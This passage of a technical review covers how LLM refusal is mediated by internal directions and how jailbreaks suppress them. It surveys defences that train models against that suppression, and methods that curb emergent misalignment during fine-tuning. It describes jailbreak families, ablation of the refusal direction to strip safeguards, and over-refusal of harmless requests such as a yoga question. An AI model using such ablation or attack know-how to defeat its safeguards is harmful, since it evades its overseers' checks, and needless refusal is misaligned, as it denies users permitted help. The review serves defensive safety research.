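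How much of the gain came from interpretability is unclear. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the highlighting separately from the suggested replacements, which can be ranked using only the classifier's scores. They also did not compare training on failures found with the tool against training on an equal number found without it. The time taken to find a failure also depends on the tester, since the researchers used different tactics from the contractors and found more blatant failures.

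Highlighting also shows which words matter in one example but not why, so people still have to find failures one at a time. If many failures share an internal cause, training can target that cause directly.

### The refusal direction

The best-studied candidate for a shared cause is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

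Suppose a layer has two dimensions, harmful requests have an average activation of (2.3, 1.4), and harmless requests have an average of (1.1, −0.2). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing by the length gives a refusal direction of $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The average projection on $r$ is 2.5 for harmful requests and 0.5 for harmless ones.

A real model yields one such vector for each layer at each token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. Arditi and colleagues picked the vector that worked best on a separate set of requests. It had to stop refusals when ablated and cause them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

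Plain ablation sets the projection on $r$ to zero. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, set it to the average for harmless requests instead:

$$h' = h - (r^\top h)\,r + \mu\, r$$

Here $\mu$ is the average projection for harmless requests. For an activation $h = (3, 1)$, the projection is $3\times0.6 + 1\times0.8 = 2.6$. Subtracting $2.6\,r = (1.56, 2.08)$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, and adding $\mu\,r = 0.5\,r = (0.3, 0.4)$ gives $(1.74, -0.68)$. The new activation has a projection of 0.5, the average for harmless requests, and its component perpendicular to $r$ has not changed.

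The added term matters when harmless requests do not lie near zero along $r$. Yu and colleagues found this to be true in Llama-3-8B, so setting the projection to zero there may fail to stop refusals and may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. In early small-scale tests, zeroing the projection noticeably damaged performance. Harmless requests lie closer to zero in Gemma-2B, one of the models Arditi and colleagues used, which may explain why they saw no such damage.

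Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction controls refusal by removing it and by adding it. Ablating it at every layer and token position made the models answer many of the 100 harmful requests they had nearly always refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga, which one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal in these tests, though Arditi and colleagues say its meaning is unclear and it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

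Even though the direction controls refusal, it is a good training target only if jailbreaks work by suppressing it. Arditi and colleagues examined this for one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen-1.8B. Adding the suffix to 128 harmful requests lowered the similarity of their activations to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The optimised suffix also shifted the attention of the eight heads that contribute most to the direction from the request to the suffix.

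### Testing whether jailbreaks suppress the direction

Yu and colleagues extended the question to four families of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: optimised suffixes, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and a fixed set of human-written templates. For each family, they kept only the successful attacks and measured how far each one moved the model's average activation from that of the original requests.

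They first measured the cosine similarity between the direction of this movement and the opposite of the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. All four families moved activations against the refusal direction, and the similarity was well above that for a random split of the requests.

This geometric result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance, but only 9% of the movement's squared length would lie along the refusal direction, and the real cause might be in the other 91%. The analysis also includes only successful attacks, whose activations may resemble those of harmless requests simply because the model accepts both.

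In the second test, Yu and colleagues reran the successful attacks, but at each layer they set the activations' projection on the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests. In the two-dimensional example, this would raise the projection of (1.74, −0.68) from 0.5 back to 2.5 and give (2.94, 0.92), without undoing the attack's other changes. Attack success rates fell sharply for all four families on all three models. If the movement along $r$ had been only a by-product of the attack, restoring that one component should have made little difference.

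The causal test is stronger evidence than the geometric one, but it also has a weakness. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it might block an attack that had worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues report that restoration barely changed scores on two general benchmarks, which suggests that the models did not start refusing everything. However, their table labels the condition as ablation, while the text describes restoration. A better control would restore the same component on harmless requests that look dangerous and count the refusals.

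Yu and colleagues also tested whether suppressing the direction is close to the most damaging perturbation an adversary could choose. They ranked it against 99 random perturbations of the same length by how much each lowered the model's preference for refusing over complying. Directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But almost all random directions in such a large space have little to do with refusal, so outranking them is easy. Comparing the direction with a perturbation found by gradient search, as in latent adversarial training, would be more informative.

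These results support developers using the refusal direction as a training target, as Yu and colleagues went on to do. The training would teach the model to refuse harmful requests even when this direction is missing from its activations. The model would then have to rely on other information in its activations, so the next question is what that information is.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

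Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from the signal to refuse it. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template text between the request and the answer.

The model's mistakes help distinguish harmfulness from refusal, which normally go together. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled those for accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the earlier position and mainly refusal at the later one.

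Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position. To distinguish the resulting directions, they followed a harmless request by asking the model whether the request could cause harm, to which the correct reply was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

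The distinction matters because jailbreaks do not all affect the same signal. Zhao and colleagues classified successful jailbreak prompts using only the harmfulness signal. The table shows the share of these prompts that this method still identified as harmful.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Prompt template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
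| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Optimised suffixes mostly suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. Ablating the refusal direction during training imitates this failure well, and the model can learn to refuse based on the remaining harmfulness signal. Persuasive rewriting often weakens the harmfulness signal itself, so the same training may do little against it.

Training against persuasion would require perturbing the harmfulness direction at the earlier position. This is riskier because a model that has to refuse without a clear harmfulness signal has less information for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it might learn to refuse both. Training on varied persuasive prompts may be safer, since these prompts preserve any other clues to harm in the request.

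Zhao and colleagues also question Yu and colleagues' claim that their geometric result shows the attacks make harmful requests look benign to the model. Yu and colleagues took the refusal direction from a late position, where activations mostly reflect whether the model will refuse, so similarity to harmless requests there does not show that the model has misjudged the harm. This criticism does not apply to the restoration test, which depends only on what happens to the answers.

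### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may also involve several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of request. Some categories covered harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others called for refusal because the request lacked information, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated the model as a person. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

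Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. On Gemma-2-9B at the reported strength, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Their effects differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as a moral objection or a short expression of confusion.

Ablation gave very different results. The table shows how many normally refused harmful requests a model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues ablated one direction.

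| Requests used to compute the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| A mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture is still a single direction, so these results do not contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, whose harmful requests came from four datasets. But they show that a direction computed from one category can miss most of what supports refusal in other cases. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all the categories and a larger set specific to one or a few. A training target should cover the common core, which is easiest to do by computing the direction from a wide mixture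 of requests.

Even a well-chosen direction may not be the only one that controls refusal. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety in many languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who used gradients to search for such directions and found multi-dimensional cones of them. In a cone, any combination of the basic directions with positive weights also works, so even two basic directions give infinitely many. If a model has such a cone, training it to withstand the loss of one direction might leave it vulnerable along another. Training against a perturbation that varies within the cone would be better.

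The number of directions also seems to depend on a model's earlier training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that when most refusals in the training data open with the same words, training can concentrate the change to the model's activations in a few directions. Refusal then becomes nearly one-dimensional and easier to remove by ablation. More varied openings can spread the change across more directions and make ablation less effective. Developers therefore cannot assume that a target found in one model will suit another. In some cases, changing the refusal data may remove part of the weakness without adversarial training.

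*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measures the number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, needed to cover 80% of the variation. Refusals of harmless requests need substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones. A single direction might therefore be a good target for preserving correct refusals but a poor one for reducing mistaken refusals.

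### Tracing a jailbreak through single features

An average direction can show that refusal has weakened, but not which parts of the model weakened it. An attribution graph gives more detail by showing how much one feature influences another on a given prompt. The features usually come from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time.

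Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, used such graphs to look for safety features that jailbreaks switch off. In their graphs, the connection from feature $a$ to feature $b$ has the weight

$$w_{a\to b} = d_a \cdot e_b$$

where $d_a$ is the vector that $a$ adds to the residual stream and $e_b$ is the vector that $b$ uses to read from it. A negative weight means that $a$ suppresses $b$. For example, suppose a harmful request contributes 5 to a safety feature's input and other features contribute −2. The total is 3, and the feature is active. If a fictional framing activates more suppressors and changes their contribution to −6, the total falls to −1 and the feature becomes inactive. A method that examines only active features would then overlook it.

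Swain and Dutta selected 50 candidate features in each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They set one feature at a time to zero on harmful requests that the model had refused. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates changed at least one refusal into a harmful answer, and the most important feature changed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

Next they had an attacker model reword refused requests until the target model complied, and compared each feature before and after the rewording. Because the underlying request stayed the same, this comparison is cleaner than one between unrelated harmful and harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, six of ten safety features became less active, with one falling from 44.1 to 19.9. The suppression on each of the six rose to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its earlier level.

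To test whether suppression could cause compliance, Swain and Dutta kept the prompts unchanged and strengthened the suppressors directly. At eight times their normal activation, the suppressors lowered the safety features by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into compliance. Strengthening random features from the same layers by the same factor turned only 5% of refusals into compliance. Suppression can therefore defeat refusal, though it failed to do so in most cases.

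The reverse intervention, restoring one safety feature on a successful jailbreak, rarely brought the refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features together. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' success with restoration, because a direction in the residual stream can combine the effects of many features. The result also makes a direction or a group of features a more promising training target than a single feature.

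Jailbreaks don't always disrupt the feature that matters most for refusal. On Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose removal changed 82.5% of refusals became 16% more active under the jailbreak. A researcher who chose a target by ablation alone might therefore train the model against a failure that these jailbreaks don't cause. Researchers also need to measure how real attacks affect the feature.

Swain and Dutta's results also suggest caution about the refusal direction on more varied prompts. They used it to separate refused harmful requests from harmless ones in a large jailbreak dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the direction scored 0.546 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B. A classifier based on their candidate features and the suppression acting on them scored 0.788 and 0.719. The direction's poor scores suggest that an average over requests can miss much of the variation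 in how a model handles harm, though the direction may still have a causal role.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, reach a different conclusion about suppression. They compared graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and jailbreak prompts on Llama-2-7B. Four of the jailbreaks succeeded. Success did not correlate with the number of suppressed features (r = −0.127), but did correlate with how much the strength of the main paths through the graph changed (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). They therefore suggest that jailbreaks route computation around the safety features, and that defences should protect whole paths.

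This is weak evidence for choosing a target. It rests on four successful jailbreaks, and the prompts in each pair also made different requests, so the changes in the graph may reflect the new subject as well as the jailbreak. The path measure was zero for all 500 further pairs with less closely related subjects, because the two graphs shared almost no features. Wagle and colleagues also removed the three most strongly activated new features from each of the four jailbreaks, but the model still did not refuse any of them. This experiment shows no improvement in robustness, although they write in their abstract that targeted interventions improved it.

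### What makes a mechanism a good target

Researchers who train against an identified mechanism assume that it causes the failure and accounts for most of it. They can test causation in two ways. First, they can produce the internal change without the attack and check whether the model fails. Second, they can undo the change during an attack and check whether the model recovers. The refusal direction passes both tests in several models, while single safety features often pass the first but rarely the second.

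Researchers have to count attacks to test how much of the failure a mechanism explains. Suppose 100 varied jailbreaks succeed and restoring a direction stops 80 of them. Even perfect training against the loss of that direction might leave the other 20 working. The 80 may also be an overestimate, because restoring the direction can force a refusal even when the attack worked through a different mechanism. The count also depends on which attacks are sampled, since a direction may explain the success of nearly all optimised suffixes but few persuasive prompts.

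Yu and colleagues saw a limit of this kind after training Llama-3-8B against the loss of the refusal direction. Some optimised-text attacks still worked, often by getting the model to answer in slang or in another language, such as Italian. The harmless requests used to compute the direction contained little of either. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests, which might allow the same training to stop these attacks. If restoring the new direction still failed to stop them, researchers would need to look for a second mechanism.

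## Training against an identified mechanism

LAT searches for a damaging perturbation at every update. Researchers who already know which direction jailbreaks suppress can skip the search and remove that direction directly. Yu and colleagues developed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) from this idea, and several groups have since modified it.

### How ReFAT works

The training data contain 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations with helpful answers, and 150 harmless requests that look dangerous, also with helpful answers. Every four updates, the algorithm samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, runs the current model on them, and recomputes the refusal direction at each layer. For about half of the harmful examples, it then removes this direction from roughly the last three quarters of the layers, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.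 The model processes the other harmful examples and all the harmless ones with the direction intact.

In symbols, ReFAT minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid H(x) - b\,R)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid H(x))\big]$$

Here $D_r$ contains harmful requests paired with refusals, and $D_u$ contains harmless requests paired with helpful answers. $H(x)$ is the model's activations on request $x$, and $R$ is the set of refusal directions for the affected layers. The switch $b$ is 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The first term falls when the model refuses harmful requests both with and without the refusal directions, and the second discourages the model from refusing everything. Unlike the min-max problem, this objective needs no inner search, because a few forward passes are enough to compute the perturbation.

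The training step omits $\mu\,r$, the term in Yu and colleagues' ablation formula that restores the harmless average. In preliminary experiments, that term slowed training and improved the results little. Their description is somewhat unclear about what the step removes. The text describes removing the direction, which would reduce the projection of the earlier example activation, (3, 1), from 2.6 to zero. The formula subtracts the whole difference vector, (1.2, 1.6) in that example, which leaves (1.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0.6, close to the harmless average of 0.5. Under the second reading, the average harmful activation would become equal to the average harmless one, so the restoring term would be unnecessary.

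ReFAT is a small automatic version of the loop because it re-estimates the refusal direction as the model changes. It computes the direction, trains the model to refuse without it, and computes it again in the changed model, dozens of times in one pass through the data. Because it always computes the same difference in means, it can track a refusal direction that moves but cannot discover a different kind of weakness. The procedure also doesn't check that the new direction still controls refusal.

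### What ReFAT improves

Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT on 400 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three models that judged the answers. Refusal training used the same data as ReFAT but never removed the direction, so it serves as the control.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
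| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Prompts from a genetic algorithm | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

Refusal training hardly changed the success rates of optimised suffixes and rewriting, while ReFAT more than halved both, so the additional refusal examples cannot explain the gain. Compared with LAT, ReFAT did worse against optimised suffixes and better against rewriting. Its largest advantage came when the researchers removed the refusal direction, as they had during training. Removing the direction still often made the trained model open in a friendly, compliant tone, but the model usually went on to decline.

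The comparison with LAT is imperfect because Yu and colleagues tested a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, rather than retraining one on the same data as ReFAT. They did retrain a method that perturbs the prompt's token vectors. ReFAT resisted rewriting attacks better than that method on all three models, scoring 11.5% compared with 16.1% on Llama-3-8B, 21.8% compared with 45.7% on Mistral-7B, and 8.8% compared with 14.8% on Gemma-7B (lower is better). Against optimised suffixes, ReFAT was slightly worse on Llama and slightly better on the other two.

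ReFAT's saving in computation is clearer. It needs on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, while LAT needs 11 of each, so ReFAT uses about a ninth as many passes. R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.9% to 65.2% with ReFAT and to 63.8% with LAT.

Yu and colleagues did not train a control model with random directions removed on the same schedule, so it is unclear how much the choice of direction matters. Disturbing a model in almost any way may provide some protection, as the control experiments by Merzouk and colleagues suggested for LAT. The comparison with refusal training cannot separate that effect from the effect of choosing the right direction.

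ReFAT still fails on some prompts that push the model to use slang or another language. Re-estimating the direction every four updates does not help if every sample comes from the same narrow data.

### Varying how often the direction disappears

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepRefusal, a method that estimates the direction once, before training starts. During training, it randomly selects each layer and each token position with probability $p$, and removes the direction wherever both are selected. With $p = 0.5$, this removes the direction from a given activation about a quarter of the time. The method also starts some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and teaches the model to refuse from there.

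Their most useful experiment varies $p$ while keeping the data and the harmful openings the same. This is close to a direct test of whether an internal finding improves adversarial training. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of results give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Probability $p$ | Request disguised as code | Optimised suffix | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
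|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Occasionally removing the direction during training nearly eliminated the code disguise's success, even though the disguise was not in the training data. With LAT, the disguise succeeded 49.2% of the time in the same comparison. Why removing the direction helped more is less certain. At $p = 0.3$, the disguise almost never worked, but removing the direction still broke 73.5% of refusals, so the model depended heavily on the direction. The training must therefore have helped in some way besides making the direction dispensable, perhaps by making the refusal signal harder for a prompt to suppress.

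Above $p = 0.5$, the model gains little further protection and refuses many more harmless requests. The results also vary across models. On Mistral-7B, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of the code disguise only from 86.5% to 73.5%.

Xie and colleagues also tried re-estimating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found that the moving direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal. When they removed the refusal direction after training, attacks succeeded 75.8% of the time on the model trained with the moving direction and 0.2% of the time on the one trained with a fixed direction. The 75.8% figure conflicts with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT, though the two procedures differ in where and how often they remove the direction.

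The moving version may also have failed for an unrelated reason. When an attacker supplied the start of the answer, the moving version gave harmful answers 76.2% of the time. The training examples with harmful openings should have prevented this, since they reduced the rate to 3.0% even when the direction was not removed. The experiment is therefore a reason to check each new direction before training on it, but it does not show that re-estimation itself is harmful.

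Xie and colleagues report better results in other languages. They tested 440 harmful requests from a public multilingual benchmark in each of Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. DeepRefusal cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 20–29%, depending on the language, to below 1%. On Mistral-7B, it cut the rate to below 6% in every language, including French, in which 57% of requests had previously succeeded. But these requests were already translated, so they do not test the attack that defeated ReFAT, in which suffixes pushed the model to answer an English request in a different language or register.

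### Removing every direction found so far

Training a model to refuse without one refusal direction may only make it depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address this with ten rounds of search and training. In each round, a gradient search finds a direction that causes refusals when added to the model's activations and prevents them when removed. The algorithm then removes this direction and all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless requests, where nothing is removed, a penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original model's.

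After $k$ rounds, removal changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the $k$ directions found so far. Suppose the first round finds (1, 0, 0) and the second finds (0.6, 0.8, 0). If training removed only the second direction from the activation (3, 1, 2), it would leave (1.44, −1.08, 2). The remaining component of 1.44 along the first direction could still trigger a refusal, so the model could return to its old mechanism. Removing both directions leaves (0, 0, 2), and the model has to build a new signal in the third dimension.

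A control experiment supports removing the whole list of directions in each training round. Coalson and Hong trained a second Llama-3-8B model, removing only the newest direction each round. When they later removed all ten directions together, attack success against that model rose from 0% to 97%, but it rose only to 1% against the model trained with the whole list removed. The second model had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they were not independent backups.

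The rounds also improved resistance to prompt-based attacks. On Gemma-2-2B, the average success rate across four attacks fell from 54.8% before training to 1.2% after seven rounds, and further rounds added little. Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for LAT, 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 11.1% for refusal training with harmful openings. The difference from LAT was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The method had a clearer advantage over LAT in harmless requests answered (88.5% against 77.6%) and in computation, since each update needed about two forward and two backward passes instead of 11 of each.

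Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of this comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. They used DeepRefusal to represent methods that remove a single direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much ten rounds improve on ReFAT.

Another of their experiments provides a control for the claim that jailbreaks suppress refusal. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received only refusal training with harmful openings, one obfuscation attack succeeded on 82% of requests and reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction lowered the attack's success rate to 0%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The effect therefore depended on the specific direction, not just the size of the intervention. This addresses one alternative explanation for Yu and colleagues' restoration results, though only for one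 attack on one model.

After ten rounds, the trained Llama-3-8B model still gave harmful answers more than 83% of the time when an attacker supplied the start of the answer. The obfuscation attack that had worked on Gemma-2-9B succeeded on 21.5% of requests after the ten rounds, whereas LAT stopped it completely.

The search also became less informative. On Llama-3-8B, the first five directions were active on harmful requests, but the last five were barely active on any prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds made the model encode refusal in nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot capture. If so, researchers repeating the loop would eventually need a different interpretability tool, even though the model was still improving against the attacks.

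The refusals in the training data may also affect what the search finds. Coalson and Hong had each model write its own training answers. On Gemma-2-2B, attack success was 46.8% lower than with answers from a fixed dataset, which contained another model's refusals. The opening words of a refusal may matter most. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter model to the training loss on the first token of refusals. A defence that teaches thousands of refusals with the same opening may therefore make refusal depend on a few directions again.

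### Making the direction harder to find

Anyone who downloads an open model can estimate its refusal direction and edit the parameters to remove it permanently. Training a model to refuse even when one estimated direction is removed may not be enough, because an attacker can estimate another from different prompts or at a different layer. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ReFAT and similar methods in *INSEP*. Their alternative makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction, while preserving the model's refusals and helpful answers.

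INSEP measures how far apart the two groups are at a layer by

$$d = \frac{(\mu_{harm}-\mu_{safe})^2}{\sigma^2_{harm}+\sigma^2_{safe}}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average projection on the refusal direction and $\sigma^2$ its variance. With averages of 2.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5, $d$ is 4. If training moves the averages to 1.6 and 1.4 without changing the variances, $d$ falls to 0.04, and the difference between the averages reveals little about how the model refuses. At every step, an adversary selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate, and the model trains on those. The direction moves with the model, as in ReFAT.

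Brugere and colleagues retrained six earlier defences, including ReFAT and LAT, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP had the best average combined score for safety and usefulness. A defence that produces evasive or incoherent answers can look safe if usefulness isn't also measured.

For developers of open models, this may be a better aim than protecting one estimated direction, but it complicates the feedback loop. Researchers found the refusal weakness because harmful and harmless requests produced different average activations. If training removes that difference, the same analysis will reveal less about how the model refuses, to safety researchers as well as attackers.

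### Using a circuit to narrow the search

Researchers can also use an internal finding to reduce the computation LAT's search needs, without choosing the perturbation themselves. The search accounts for about two thirds of LAT's computation when it takes eight gradient steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* runs this search on a surrogate, a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed. It then applies the perturbation to the full model and trains that model to resist it.

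To decide which neurons the surrogate keeps, the method scores neuron $j$ by

$$s_j = \sum \left| a_j \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $L$ is the loss, and the sum runs over the tokens of a small sample of ordinary training examples. The derivative shows how strongly a small change in the activation affects the loss. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a derivative of 0.1 contributes 0.4, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a derivative of 2 contributes 1. The second neuron is less active but more important to the search. The highest-scoring neurons turned out to lie mostly in the early and middle layers.

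The choice of score made a large difference. When the researchers instead selected neurons in a small film-review classifier by differences in their mean activations, an optimised-text attack succeeded 97% of the time after training, compared with 33% using the score above. The same method can find a direction that controls refusal, but here it failed to find the neurons needed for a useful adversary.

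The method also reduces the number of parameters the defence has to train. It leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to the activations in a few dimensions, using at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model contains. The correction has to cover enough of the text to work well. Extending it from the last token to the last 20 reduced attack success on the small classifier from 61% to 26%.

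Removing a quarter of the neurons reduces the computation per update by about 20%. Combined with the small correction, the average reduction relative to LAT is 29.6%. The reduction was 41% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 31% for one with 1.4 billion, and 16% for the largest, with 8 billion. Robustness also fell moderately. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the optimised-text attack succeeded 26% of the time, against 10% with LAT, and random added text succeeded 38% of the time, against 6%.

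These experiments covered only classifiers, which choose a label for a text, so the savings and losses may differ for models that write open-ended answers. ReFAT saves far more computation because it skips the search, but it needs a direction that controls the behaviour. The surrogate needs only gradients from the task, so developers could use it for failures whose mechanism they don't understand.

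### Controlling what fine-tuning teaches

Developers can also intervene on an internal direction to stop a model from learning something unwanted. This matters for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to give poor financial advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money.

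Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It removes directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without relying on those concepts. In the same year, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. It steers the activations towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to prevent the model from acquiring that trait. If the steering already supplies the trait, the training examples create less pressure to change the parameters to produce it.

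CAFT and ReFAT both remove a direction during training, but for opposite reasons. ReFAT removes a signal that supports good behaviour, and it succeeds if the model learns to behave well without that signal. CAFT removes a concept that could support bad behaviour, so it fails if the model learns the bad behaviour some other way. CAFT and preventative steering also differ from adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well under a perturbation. They try to control what the model learns from its data, and they have no adversary searching for the worst case. A model could avoid learning a bad trait from one dataset and still be easy to jailbreak.

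Stopping the fine-tuning early is an easier alternative. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned on average 93% of a narrow task, writing insecure code, before emergent misalignment appeared. It reports that CAFT offers a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, but requires interpretability work for each model. The extra 7% of task performance may not justify that work, unless early stopping fails or the fine-tuning has to continue for other reasons.

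Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared preventative steering with a method that penalises individual features. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give incorrect financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features had changed. They then steered the candidate features one at a time and kept the 20 that caused misalignment in the original model when steered in one direction and reduced it in the fine-tuned model when steered in the other.

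Next they fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty for changing those features in the harmful direction. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty at each token is

$$\max\big(0,\; z_\theta - z_{base}\big)^2$$

where $z_\theta$ is the feature's activation in the model during training and $z_{base}$ its activation in the original model. If the original activation is 2, an increase to 5 costs 9, while a decrease to 1 costs nothing. For features that protect against misalignment, the sign is reversed. The model can therefore change freely as long as it does not strengthen the identified mechanism.

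Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. The rate was 21% with a moderate penalty and 2.8% with a very strong one, but 12% of the answers under the very strong penalty were incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the one they monitored, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence.

The same 20 features, found using only financial advice, also worked when the researchers fine-tuned models on other subjects, such as law and car repair. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1%. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the model had to keep one bad behaviour without generalising it, which is harder than what most practical uses would require.

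Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method preserved more of the intended task than preventative steering did at similar reductions in misalignment. It also had a better trade-off than penalising every change in the model's outputs. They did not compare it with CAFT. Penalising random features brought no benefit, and penalising features chosen only because their activations had changed brought a partial one, so the causal test contributed to the method's benefit.

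When fine-tuning continued for several more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. To find out why, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced selected activations in the fine-tuned model with those of the original model on the same prompts. Replacing the activations at the monitored layer as the model wrote each word eliminated the misalignment, even though they left the later layers unchanged. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, outside the 20 penalised features.

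They then repeated their search on the misaligned model and found new features that could control its behaviour. When training ran longer, penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower than penalising the old ones alone. Examining the failure had given them a better target for the next round. But the new features came from the same layer and sparse autoencoder as the old ones, so the search could still miss a mechanism that the autoencoder doesn't represent.

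## Using readings of a model's internals as a training signal

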